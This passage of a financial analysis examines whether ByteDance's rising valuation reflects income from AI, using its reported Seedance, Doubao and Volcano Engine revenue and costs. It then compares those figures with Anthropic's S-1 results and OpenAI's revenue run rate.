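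ByteDance's revenue is a better test. It grew by around 30 percent in the year Hoogewerf was describing. If investors had kept paying the same amount for each dollar of revenue, Zhang's fortune would also have risen by about 30 percent, which leaves a fairly small part of the 43 percent rise to explain.

The growth came largely from businesses older than Doubao. According to now財經, the foreign business, where TikTok is the main product, supplied almost half of the increase in 2025, though it had made only about 25 percent of revenue the year before. now財經 credits strong growth in TikTok's international advertising and shopping for the increase in the first half of 2026. Shoppers bought $50.3 billion of goods through TikTok's shops in those six months, 92 percent more than a year earlier, according to 钛媒体. Most of that money goes to the sellers, but ByteDance takes a commission and sells them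 advertising.

The rise on Bloomberg's index can be split up in more detail. From March 2025 to September 2026, the estimate of Zhang's wealth grew from $57.5 billion to $105.5 billion, or by a factor of 1.83. Three changes multiply to give roughly that number:

- Bloomberg's smaller political discount raised the estimate by a factor of 1.20.
- ByteDance's yearly profit grew from about $33 billion in 2024 to about $41 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, a factor of 1.24.
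- The remaining factor, 1.23, is the increase in what investors paid for each dollar of profit.

Each accounts for about a third of the rise. This split is approximate because the profit figures come from leaks, and the calculation assumes that Zhang's stake stayed the same size and that the 10 percent discount still applied in September.

Expectations about AI appear mainly in the last factor. ByteDance's profit fell slightly in the first half of 2026, partly because of its AI spending, but investors still raised their valuations, presumably because they think the spending will pay off. The funds may also have raised them out of relief about TikTok, separately from any change Bloomberg made to its own discount, and this would appear in the same factor.

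AI probably also contributed to the profit by improving recommendations and advertising, as ByteDance's own tests suggest. But the gains in those tests were a few percent at most, while total revenue was growing by 30 percent a year. To credit AI with almost all of the increase, Hoogewerf would have to count nearly everything ByteDance's algorithms do as AI, including what they were already doing in 2019.

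A longer comparison also supports the repricing explanation. In 2021, private trades valued ByteDance at more than $250 billion, about four times that year's revenue. Caplight's $630 billion is less than three times revenue for the twelve months to June 2026. Investors now pay less for each dollar of sales than before the generative AI boom. This ratio often falls as fast-growing companies mature, so AI may still have added to ByteDance's value. But any premium for its AI has not yet offset whatever else lowered the ratio.

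### The comparison with Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the closest American equivalent to ByteDance, and the two had almost the same revenue in the first half of 2026. now財經 gives Meta's $117 billion as its revenue for last year, but this must be a mistake, because Meta's revenue was already about $164 billion in 2024.

Meta's market value of about $1.7 trillion is 2.7 times Caplight's estimate for ByteDance and more than four times the buyback valuation. If revenue continues at the same pace for a full year, investors are paying about $7.30 per dollar of Meta's annual revenue and $2.60 per dollar of ByteDance's.

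ByteDance's lower profit margin explains part of the difference. It kept less than 17 percent of its revenue as net profit in the first half of 2026, down from about 21 percent in 2024, while Meta usually keeps a much larger share. The rest probably reflects how hard ByteDance's shares are to sell, how little the company publishes about its finances and the risk of political trouble in Beijing or Washington. This is why some investors call ByteDance cheap. If those risks kept shrinking, its valuation and Zhang's fortune could rise considerably without any new AI product.

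The comparison is a problem for the argument in the Global Times. If a high valuation showed that a company was good at making money from AI, Meta would be much better at it than ByteDance. So would Anthropic, the American AI company, which investors valued at $965 billion in May 2026. The analysts could fairly object that political risk distorts the comparison, but it would then distort Zhang's fortune too, and the ranking couldn't measure income from AI.

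### What a valuation can show about AI

An investor who buys ByteDance shares is paying for profits the company may make in the future. Suppose investors come to expect AI to add $10 billion a year to ByteDance's profit from 2030. At 15 times profit, that would make the company worth $150 billion more in 2030, and perhaps $100 billion more today, allowing for the wait. Zhang's 21 percent stake would gain $21 billion at once, even if ByteDance's AI products were losing money and continued to do so for years.

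According to 钛媒体, Zhang said at an internal meeting that ByteDance would not truly catch up with the most advanced AI until 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Anyone who buys the shares for the company's AI is probably betting more on the next decade than on this year's income.

Large investors' willingness to pay more for ByteDance while its profit fell is still a reason to think that its AI could become a good business. Such investors often see more of a private company's finances than the public does, and they lose money if they are wrong. But Son's losses show the danger of relying too heavily on investors' judgment. He lost more than 90 percent of his paper wealth in the months after the internet bubble burst in March 2000, according to 每日经济新闻. Investors were right that the internet would make enormous amounts of money, but many of them had invested far too early and paid far too much for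 the wrong companies.

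## What ByteDance earns from AI and what it spends

ByteDance has disclosed one total for its AI income. On 30 July 2026, it announced that its large-model business had reached an annual run rate of $4 billion, based on average consumption in July, according to 财新's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). The same day, ByteDance split the team behind its office software, Feishu, between Doubao and Volcano Engine to strengthen its AI sales to companies.

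### What the $4 billion covers

The company gave no breakdown. In a cloud business, "consumption" normally means metered use that customers pay for, so most of the total is probably access to Seedance and the Doubao language models, which Volcano Engine sells by the token. The total may also include subscriptions. It almost certainly excludes advertising and shopping revenue, even where AI helps generate it, so it measures direct AI revenue. ByteDance's own apps use its models heavily. If the company counted any of that use at an internal price, it earned less than $4 billion from outside customers.

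ByteDance has never earned $4 billion from AI in a year, though The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026) treats the run rate as yearly income. Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue in 2025 was only about 1.5 billion yuan ($221 million), according to Cheng's *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine’s MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*. The initial target for 2026 was 10 billion yuan. The company raised it almost every month, and in April it reached 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion), little more than half the July run rate.

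Even so, the large-model business is growing very fast. Its July run rate is about 27 billion yuan, or 18 times Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue for 2025. That multiple overstates the growth, because it compares a run rate with a full year's revenue and the large-model business may include more than MaaS. But even half that multiple would be exceptional growth for a business of this size, and it is the best evidence the Chinese analysts could have used.

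AI accounts for a very small share of ByteDance's revenue. The company took in about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, or $240 billion at an annual rate. AI revenue, at July's annual rate of $4 billion, is 1.7 percent of that. The true share is probably a little lower, since ByteDance usually sells more in the second half. Direct AI revenue also can't explain much of the company's growth. First-half revenue rose by about $28 billion from a year earlier, and even at the July rate, AI would have brought in only $2 billion over six months.

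ByteDance has not published a newer total, but it has given a figure for one product, Doubao Work, an AI agent for office tasks that it launched on 25 August. *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026) reported that by 18 November the product had 8 million daily users and more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) of annual recurring revenue from companies.

This $300 million can't simply be added to the $4 billion, though. Both figures are labelled ARR, but ByteDance based the July figure on a month's use, while "recurring revenue" usually means the yearly value of subscriptions and contracts. Some of the $300 million may also not be new revenue, because Doubao's business version includes Feishu's documents, meetings and chat, which companies were already paying for. ByteDance may also have to share some of the income, because Doubao Work now also offers models from Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek,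 each of which uses up a customer's allowance at a different rate (吕, 2026, *豆包工作日活突破800万，企业客户ARR突破20亿元*).

### Seedance

Tian Feng's example of real cash flow was Seedance. In early June, Chinese media reported that Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance had released in February, was earning more than 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) a month. According to 王, in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔*, demand over the Lunar New Year was so heavy that some users waited hours for a clip of ten-odd seconds, and Volcano Engine began to reserve its computing power for companies with contracts. The biggest customers were makers of short dramas, which are phone serials with very brief episodes. They used Seedance to replace location shoots, extras and special effects.

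At Volcano Engine's conference on 23 June, Tan Dai disputed the revenue reports. 第一财经's *火山引擎谭待：Seedance2.0收入没有传言那么高* (2026) covers his reply to a rumour that Seedance earned 33 to 40 million yuan a day, and that makers of short dramas and animated comics were spending 50 million yuan a day on AI tools, 40 million of it on Seedance. Tan said that all the circulating figures were too high, and that short dramas were only a small part of Seedance's business. He also mentioned manufacturing, self-driving cars and robotics, where companies use generated video as training data. 财联社's *火山引擎总裁澄清Seedance收入传闻* (2026) adds that he saw no sign of demand peaking.

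The rumoured figure looks too high. If dramas alone brought in 40 million yuan a day, they would account for all of Seedance's income, with nothing coming from advertisers or factories. Spending of 50 million yuan a day also comes to about 18 billion yuan a year. The Next Web reports that the research firm DataEye expects the whole Chinese market for AI short dramas to reach 40 billion yuan in 2026. Producers would therefore be spending nearly half of that on AI tools. One producer keeps computing below a third of production costs because the work is unprofitable above that level.

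Tan gave more detail in an interview with the business outlet 36Kr, which KrASIA published in English as *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices, will decide the MaaS*. He would not discuss specific revenue figures, but said that Seedance supplied more than half of Volcano Engine's MaaS income and that overseas markets made up almost half of Seedance's business. The overseas share is surprising, because 王 wrote weeks earlier that ByteDance had not fully opened Seedance to foreign developers and that the income came mainly from China and parts of Asia. Tan may have been counting Chinese software firms that sell Seedance's videos or tools abroad.

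His remarks allow a rough check of the 1 billion yuan figure against the July total. A run rate of $4 billion is about 2.2 billion yuan a month. If nine-tenths of that was MaaS, and Seedance still supplied more than half of MaaS, then Seedance earned at least 1 billion yuan in July. The reports were therefore probably premature rather than far off. Tan also has a commercial reason to play them down, since customers who hear how much a supplier is making tend to ask for a discount.

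Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct costs of serving a customer, which for a model are mostly computing. 36氪's *揭秘字节 Seedance* (2026) cites an earlier report of a 70 percent gross margin, along with estimates of 90 percent from several people in the industry. Tan said the margin was not that high. None of these people published a calculation, so 70 percent is best treated as a rough upper estimate.

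Gross margin also excludes the cost of developing the model. Seedance 2.0 took its present form because Zeng Yan, the researcher in charge of it, wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters. Some colleagues thought half that size was safer because computing was scarce, but an executive offered to find extra resources. ByteDance paid for that training before Seedance 2.0 earned anything, and it has to pay again for each new version, such as Seedance 2.5, which it released in the summer.

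By September the business looked weaker. On 16 September, the day the Global Times published its article, the Chinese trade report *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价*, from 钛媒体, described Seedance's salespeople offering discounts for the first time. It said one reseller could get Seedance 2.0 for as little as 55 percent of the list price. The cause was H3, a video model that the Chinese company MiniMax released on 31 July and then let customers run on their own computers. H3 cost about 0.1 yuan per second of video, while Seedance cost more than 0.4 yuan even after the discounts.

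An anonymous source close to ByteDance told 钛媒体 that Seedance's revenue had recently begun to fall, and that H3 had taken about 20 percent of the market's customers, mostly small ones. The 20 percent is a guess, but the discounts are easier to believe, because the reseller quoted actual prices and a company doesn't usually cut prices when it has more demand than it can serve. Producers still preferred Seedance for realistic actors and complicated movement, but many had started using a cheaper model for other shots.

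The studios' own income was shrinking too. AI let every studio make more dramas, but viewers didn't have more hours to watch them. Some studios were laying off staff. A studio with a budget of 60,000 or 70,000 yuan for a drama can't easily spend 30,000 on a video model when ten thousand views earn a few dozen yuan. If 钛媒体's sources are right, ByteDance's July run rate reflected spending near the peak of a boom, and the income since then depends on whether advertisers, manufacturers and foreign customers replace the studios as customers.

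### Tokens, prices and market share

Volcano Engine also sells language models, and Tan expects them to become the larger business. At the June conference, it announced that Doubao models were processing more than 180 trillion tokens a day. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) put the figure at 100 trillion in March, up more than 60 percent in under two months, so traffic roughly tripled between late January and June. KrASIA reports a rise of only 50 percent since the end of 2025, which can't be right because it would mean traffic was higher in December than in March.

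ByteDance earns little from most of this traffic. Doubao models process 180 trillion tokens a day, or about 66 quadrillion a year, so a run rate of $4 billion works out at about 6 US cents per million tokens.

Volcano Engine's prices are far higher than that. Doubao 2.1 Pro, the flagship language model it released in June, costs 6 yuan (about 90 cents) per million tokens of input and 30 yuan ($4.40) per million of output, according to 第一财经. A customer who sends in a million tokens of documents and gets back 100,000 tokens of answers pays 9 yuan, or $1.30. Input that the model has already processed and stored costs 1.2 yuan per million tokens. A second model, Turbo, is half the price, but even its stored input, at about 9 cents per million tokens, costs more than the average.

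The average is so low because customers don't pay for most of the tokens. 虎嗅's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026) points out that Tan has said the 180 trillion includes use inside ByteDance and in the Doubao app. If language models bring in half of the $4 billion and paying customers spend an average of 15 cents per million tokens, those customers would account for about 37 trillion tokens a day, a fifth of the total. The 15 cents is a guess, and a higher price would mean even fewer paid tokens.

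Seedance increases the imbalance. In March, Volcano Engine set Seedance's price at 46 yuan ($6.80) per million tokens, or about 1 yuan per second of video, according to the technology news site DoNews. At that price, 1 billion yuan a month buys about 0.7 trillion tokens a day. If Volcano Engine includes video tokens in its total, roughly half of its AI income comes from less than half a percent of its traffic. Discounts would raise that share of traffic, but not by much.

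Volcano Engine also claims 49.5 percent of China's market for public-cloud MaaS, which gives customers access to models over a shared cloud instead of on their own machines. 环球网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* attributes the figure to the research firm IDC but doesn't specify whether it measures revenue or tokens. A company with low prices can have a much larger share of tokens than of revenue. ByteDance clearly leads in China, but if the share is of revenue and applies to 2025, the whole market was worth only about 3 billion yuan ($450 million) that year.

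Volcano Engine's customer figures are a better sign of demand. It has more than a million customers, counting individual developers, and 200 companies have each used over a trillion tokens, up from 100 in December. Tan says almost none of those first 100 have left. He told 36Kr that Volcano Engine cut prices in 2024 because models were not worth more at the time, and that it can now charge more for better models. He said a customer will switch if the benefit is two or three times the cost of switching. Filming one second of an advertisement might cost 100 yuan, while Seedance can generate it for a few yuan. The September discounts suggest that this reasoning holds only while no rival offers something nearly as good for less.

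### Doubao's income and its computing bill

Doubao is much better known than Volcano Engine but earns far less. ByteDance began charging for a professional version of Doubao on 24 June, with plans at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month (about $10, $30 and $74), and kept a free version. 纪 (2026) tested the paid version in *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* and found that it can operate a user's computer, build websites and produce finished documents and slides.

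ByteDance hasn't said how many people subscribe to Doubao. The app lost 1.8 percent of its users in May, before anyone could buy a plan, so the loss can't show how many people subscribed. Huxiu (虎嗅) nevertheless concludes from the small loss that heavy users accepted the charges.

虎嗅 estimates that consumers supply less than a tenth of the $4 billion. If all of that came from subscriptions at the lowest price, Doubao would have at most roughly 3.3 million subscribers, fewer than 1 percent of its monthly users. 虎嗅 based its estimate partly on figures that predate the plans, so the actual number could be higher. It could also be much lower, since July was the first full month of charging.

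Chinese companies have reason to be careful about charging for AI. Baidu started charging for its assistant, Ernie Bot, in November 2023 but made it free again in April 2025, after DeepSeek offered a strong free model. According to Tencent research cited by 虎嗅, about 9.8 percent of Chinese consumers pay for AI, far below the American level.

Before the paid plans began, 高洪浩 and 陈佳惠 of the Chinese outlet LatePost estimated that the app earned less than 1 million yuan a day and spent tens of millions a day on computing. The income figure is plausible, since a 5 percent commission on the 10 million yuan of goods sold through the app each day would be 500,000 yuan.

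The computing figure is an estimate based on Volcano Engine's public prices, adjusted for the gross margin on ByteDance's models and for how people use the app, according to an English summary by GMT8Press. For example, if Doubao's daily use would cost a customer 200 million yuan at those prices, the computing costs ByteDance 40 million yuan at a margin of 80 percent and 80 million at 60 percent. A 20-point error in the margin can therefore double the result, which may be why the reporters gave only "tens of millions".

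GMT8Press also reports that Seedance's revenue almost covered Doubao's computing costs. Seedance's revenue of 1 billion yuan a month is about 33 million a day, so Doubao's computing probably cost somewhat more than that. But after paying for its own computing, Seedance had only about 23 million yuan a day left at a 70 percent margin, which was not enough to cover Doubao's costs.

In May, the Chinese broker Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated much higher costs for ByteDance, at 132 to 240 million yuan a day, according to 虎嗅, which doesn't give the calculation. The estimate includes Doubao's free service but seems to cover more than the app, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. 虎嗅 describes the upper figure as a yearly loss of nearly 100 billion yuan, but 240 million a day comes to 88 billion a year, and that is the cost before subtracting ByteDance's AI income.

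Put into dollars per year, the estimates look like this. The rows overlap, so they can't be added up.

| | As reported | Dollars a year |
|---|---|---:|
| **Income** | | |
| All large models, July | $4 billion run rate | $4 billion |
| Seedance, early June | over 1 billion yuan a month | about $1.8 billion |
| Doubao Work, companies only, November | over 2 billion yuan a year | about $0.3 billion |
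| Doubao app, before paid plans | under 1 million yuan a day | under $0.06 billion |
| **Cost** | | |
| Doubao's computing, LatePost | tens of millions of yuan a day | roughly $1 billion to $5 billion |
| ByteDance's costs, Guolian Minsheng | 132 to 240 million yuan a day | $7 billion to $13 billion |

ByteDance's income from its models might cover the daily cost of running them by LatePost's estimate, with Doubao as a free app that is expensive to run but attracts paying customers. The income falls far short by the broker's estimate. LatePost's estimate is more useful because its method is public, but it covers only one app.

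Subscriptions alone are unlikely to cover Doubao's computing costs. If those costs are 50 million yuan a day, ByteDance would need about 22 million subscribers at 68 yuan a month to cover them. That is more than a tenth of Doubao's daily users, and it excludes the extra computing that subscribers use. 虎嗅 doubts that such a business can ever pay for itself, because a chatbot's computing bill grows with its use. But the cost of answering a given question has been falling, and ByteDance can choose how much computing to provide to people who don't pay.

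### Profit, capital spending and the loan

In the first half of 2026, ByteDance's net profit fell to $20 billion while its revenue rose around 30 percent. If profit fell by about 5 percent, in the middle of the reported single-digit range, total costs rose from roughly $71 billion to $100 billion, or 40 percent. The net profit margin had already fallen from 26 percent in 2023 to 21 percent in 2024, according to 凤凰网科技. At the 2024 margin, ByteDance would have made $25 billion in those six months, $5 billion more than it did.

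The reports attribute the fall mainly to AI, but AI shouldn't be blamed for the whole $5 billion. ByteDance was also expanding TikTok's shops, which can cost a lot in discounts and delivery before they make money. Still, $5 billion in half a year is more than the AI business would earn in a full year at its July rate. If AI caused even half of the decline, it reduced ByteDance's profit by more than it brought in from customers, since any income from AI is already included in the $20 billion.

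Profit also reflects AI spending slowly, because a company pays for servers upfront but its accounts spread the cost over the years it expects to use them. If ByteDance spent $70 billion on equipment that lasts five years, its cash would fall by $70 billion right away, but its profit would fall by only $14 billion a year. A company can therefore report a healthy profit in a year when it spends more cash than it takes in.

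The $70 billion is a real possibility, but it was reported as a figure under discussion rather than a settled plan. In December 2025 ByteDance was reportedly planning to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, and by the summer the reported figure was more than 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion). Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported in May, citing unnamed people, that the company was discussing total capital spending of up to $70 billion for the year, more than double what it spent in 2025. Capital spending covers buildings and equipment of all kinds, which may explain part of the difference between this figure and the ones for AI infrastructure.

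They said that ByteDance would pay for much of it out of its 2025 profit, which they put at roughly $50 billion. Both that figure and the $42 billion given in later reports are less than $70 billion. IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026), citing The Information, reported that ByteDance borrowed about $30 billion from banks in September, its largest loan ever. The loan and a profit of about $40 billion would add up to $70 billion, but that may be a coincidence. The reports say only that the loan might support AI spending, and profitable companies also borrow for other reasons, such as having their cash in a different country from where they need it.

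ByteDance is also trying to make its computing cheaper. It is designing its own chips for inference, which means running a trained model. 第一财经 reported in June that ByteDance was discussing an order for at least 50,000 AI chips from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX, mostly for inference. Tan said that Volcano Engine had found ways to use more lower-end chips. If these efforts succeed, handling the same traffic in a few years will cost less than LatePost's and the broker's estimates suggest.

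### Why two reports of 2025 profit disagree

ByteDance's net profit fell by more than 70 percent in 2025, to about $9 billion. By the other measure, that year's profit was $42 billion. Both figures reflect the company's AI spending, so that spending can't explain the $33 billion difference between them. The fall in net profit is therefore a poor guide to how AI spending affects profit, though critics of that spending often cite it.

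Changes in the accounting value of preferred shares could explain most of the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that investors hold preferred shares worth 15 percent of ByteDance. If the company's value rises by $220 billion, roughly the gap between its 2025 buyback price and General Atlantic's price in February 2026, those shares gain $33 billion, which ByteDance would record as a loss. Option costs also made up some of the difference.

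Li Liang, the Douyin vice president who gave the accounting explanation, conceded that ByteDance's operating margin fell in the second half of 2025 because Douyin's shopping business grew more slowly and the company invested more in new businesses, according to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*. He added that the margin fell less than reported. Operating profit leaves out the revaluation of preferred shares, so the lower margin is better evidence of pressure from AI than the 70 percent drop in profit.

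The leaked profit for the first half of 2026 seems to use the same measure as the $42 billion figure. A single-digit percentage fall to $20 billion means ByteDance earned between $20 billion and $22 billion in the first half of 2025, about half of $42 billion. The recent decline therefore probably reflects how the business performed, unlike the 70 percent fall.

### Investment and "real cash flow"

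The analysts could reply that ByteDance is investing and can afford to, since it still makes $20 billion in half a year after its AI spending. It would never have built Douyin or TikTok if it had stopped to make each new product profitable, and Doubao's free users may be worth far more later than they cost today. Tan told 36Kr that the MaaS market was still growing fivefold to tenfold every year, so giving up customers to protect this year's margin could be a serious mistake.

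The chips ByteDance buys for AI run the recommendation and advertising models behind most of its revenue, as well as Doubao and Seedance. It would therefore be unfair to set their whole cost against the $4 billion from model customers.

This is a good defence of the spending, but it doesn't support the claim that China leads in making money from AI, because it depends on advertising and shopping paying for AI until AI can pay for itself. ByteDance's old businesses give it an advantage in financing AI, since they give it time that a start-up without an audience doesn't have. The loan weakens the defence a little, because a company that funded its AI entirely from profit would not need to borrow for it.

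Seedance has paying customers who spend large sums, mostly for work, and their fees probably exceed the cost of generating their videos. Tian's phrase "real cash flow" is fair in that limited sense, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that ByteDance's AI produces more cash than it uses. Even the lowest reported plan for AI infrastructure in 2026, $23 billion, is almost six times the July run rate. If only a quarter of that went to Doubao, Seedance and the models Volcano Engine sells, it would still exceed what their customers pay in a year, even without counting electricity, salaries and interest on any borrowing.

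## How US AI companies earn their revenue

ByteDance can fund AI with money from advertising and shopping. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI labs, have no older business to draw on. They rely on customers' payments for AI and on money from investors, so nearly all of their income is direct AI revenue.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has disclosed far more about its finances than OpenAI or ByteDance. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It filed the S-1 on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. The figures for the latest quarter are unaudited, but investors can sue a company over false statements in an S-1, so these figures are much more reliable than the leaks about ByteDance.

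### Anthropic's revenue and losses

The first amendment added results for the third quarter, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, set beside the earlier ones. Subtracting the second quarter from the first-half totals gives the first quarter:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
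| January to March | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | −13% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | 19% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | 15% |

Anthropic came close to breaking even over the nine months, losing about $1.3 billion from operations on revenue of $33.2 billion. In 2025 it had lost more than $8 billion on revenue of almost $4.6 billion, according to Reuters figures in 程 (2026), *Anthropic招股书，全招了*.

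Anthropic gives two main reasons for the third-quarter loss. It spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. It also recorded $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A 12 percent lower price on the short-term contracts would also have eliminated the loss.

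The adjusted margin in the table is higher because it excludes the donation charges and the shares Anthropic gives employees as pay. Excluding the donations is reasonable if they are unusual, but the shares are a real cost because employees would otherwise want more cash.

AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives the much larger loss that has appeared in headlines, a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through convertible notes, which can turn into shares. The notes gained value along with the company, and the accounts record that gain as a loss. The same probably happened with ByteDance's preferred shares.

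### The $81 billion run rate

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $81 billion on 31 October 2026. The company calculates this by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times one month of subscription fees, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives only $67.8 billion, because Anthropic was still growing quickly.

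The gap was even wider at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's run rate had reached $9 billion, about twice what it had earned during the year.

The run rate has also grown unevenly. It was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, and Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September. That is growth of only about 9 percent in two months, followed by 14 percent in October. One month of faster growth is weak evidence of a lasting recovery, especially since Anthropic warns that run-rate growth will slow, perhaps sharply.

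### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79 percent, of its nine-month revenue from customers who pay by usage and $6.9 billion from subscribers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Most of the usage revenue comes from businesses that build Claude into their own software or give it to their staff.

Both totals include revenue from coding, Claude's best-known use, because programmers can pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by subscription or by the token. Coding probably accounts for much of the recent growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) dates the acceleration to late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 made coding agents good enough for far more work. Other office workers use Claude less. Employers pay Anthropic an average of less than $75 a month for each employee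 who uses its business product for work other than coding, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

Anthropic depends heavily on a few customers, two of which each supplied 12 percent of its revenue in 2025. The filing does not name them, but some investors have guessed that they are Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two coding tools that also offer rival models. If so, their users can switch from Claude by choosing a different model from a menu.

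By 2026 Anthropic's revenue was spread more widely among its customers. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, the five largest accounted for about 25 percent of it in the first nine months, which is still about $8 billion. But more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in the past year, up from about 950 a year earlier, and around 250 had spent at least $10 million.

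Anthropic also reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that the customers it had a year ago now spend roughly nine times as much in total, even after subtracting those who left. Companies rarely increase their spending this much on a product they are only trying out. But most of these customers have not promised to keep buying, so they can cut back just as quickly.

Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. Stricter enforcement would reduce this revenue, which would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year at October's run rate.

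### What the computing costs

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing, its largest expense, in the first half of 2026, equal to more than half of its revenue, according to *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026). It spent another $3.15 billion on staff and $3.17 billion on sales, marketing and partnerships.

Serving paying customers accounts for only a small part of the computing bill. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) puts the cost at $2.4 billion, or 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. That cost rose by 135 percent in a year, while revenue rose by about 1,300 percent. Herrera and Kahn also report $9.7 billion of computing for research and development, which is more than Franzen's total for all computing. The $9.7 billion probably includes researchers' pay. Subtracting the cost of serving customers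 from Franzen's total leaves around $6.5 billion for training, research and other uses.

Anthropic could therefore make a large profit for a while if it stopped developing new models, but probably not for long. More than 80 percent of its revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), so spending on the next model is more like a running cost than an investment the company could postpone.

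Anthropic has also promised to spend far more in future. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites the second amendment's total of $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months to September 2027, and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

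Anthropic may not have to pay the full total. The first amendment put it at $895.4 billion, including about $214 billion for agreements that Anthropic could end or that would begin only if certain conditions were met. But the total leaves out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion for agreements without a fixed price. Some of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning Anthropic pays for the computing even if it doesn't use it.

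### Gross and net revenue

AI labs sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model, and the cloud company keeps $20. The lab can record this sale in two ways:

| | Gross method | Net method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lab's revenue | $100 | $80 |
| Cloud company's share, recorded as a cost | $20 | not recorded |
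| Lab's other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Lab's profit | $20 | $20 |

Profit is the same under both methods, but the gross method makes revenue a quarter larger and lowers the profit margin from 25 percent to 20. American accounting rules allow both, and which one a company should use depends on its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

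Anthropic uses the gross method for sales through cloud partners, which means it counts the full amount customers pay as revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, as Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The choice of method greatly affects Anthropic's reported revenue, because nearly half of it comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

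If those partners keep 20 percent, as in the example, Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $73 billion by the net method. The real percentage isn't public. If Anthropic records the partners' share under sales, marketing and partnerships, its filing implies that the share was at most about 19 percent of all revenue in the first half of 2026. If it was that high and the proportion hasn't changed since, the net run rate would still be about $65 billion.

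### OpenAI

OpenAI earns money from more kinds of customer than Anthropic does. It sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and workplace plans to companies, and developers pay for its models by the token. ChatGPT Plus, the standard consumer plan, launched in 2023 at $20 a month, and OpenAI added a $200 plan for heavy users in late 2024. In early 2026 it began testing ads in ChatGPT for users in the United States on the free version and the cheapest paid plan. Like ByteDance with Doubao, OpenAI has to cover the cost of serving a very large number of free users, and advertising can earn money from those who will never subscribe.

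OpenAI, which is also unlisted, doesn't publish how much each of these brings in. In September 2026, Axios and other outlets reported that its total annualized revenue was $70 billion, which Mills corrected to $50 billion on 8 October. The higher figure included the full value of partner sales, as Anthropic's figures do, because it came from information shared with investors who wanted to compare the two companies.

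The $20 billion gap means that OpenAI's partners must keep well over a fifth of what they charge for its models. If they kept only 20 percent, the gap could be at most $14 billion, even if all of the $70 billion came through them. Less than that does, because OpenAI sells many subscriptions directly. The partners' larger share would make sense if they also ran the models on their own computers and paid for the electricity and chips.

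The $70 billion figure appeared again in late November, when *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) said OpenAI's run rate was "headed to about $70 billion". This could be a forecast, or the September figure again. It is unlikely to be a new total by OpenAI's own method, given how fast the run rate had been growing. You and Bye put it at just over $40 billion in late August, and it was $50 billion in early October. To reach $70 billion by late November, it would have had to grow another 40 percent in seven weeks.

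The best current figure for OpenAI is therefore about $50 billion by its own method, or about $70 billion by Anthropic's. Anthropic is ahead either way:

| Run rate | Anthropic, end of October | OpenAI, September to early October |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gross method | $81 billion | about $70 billion |
| Net method | about $65 billion to $73 billion | about $50 billion |

Anthropic's lead in the table is probably a little too large, because its figure is several weeks newer and both companies were growing.

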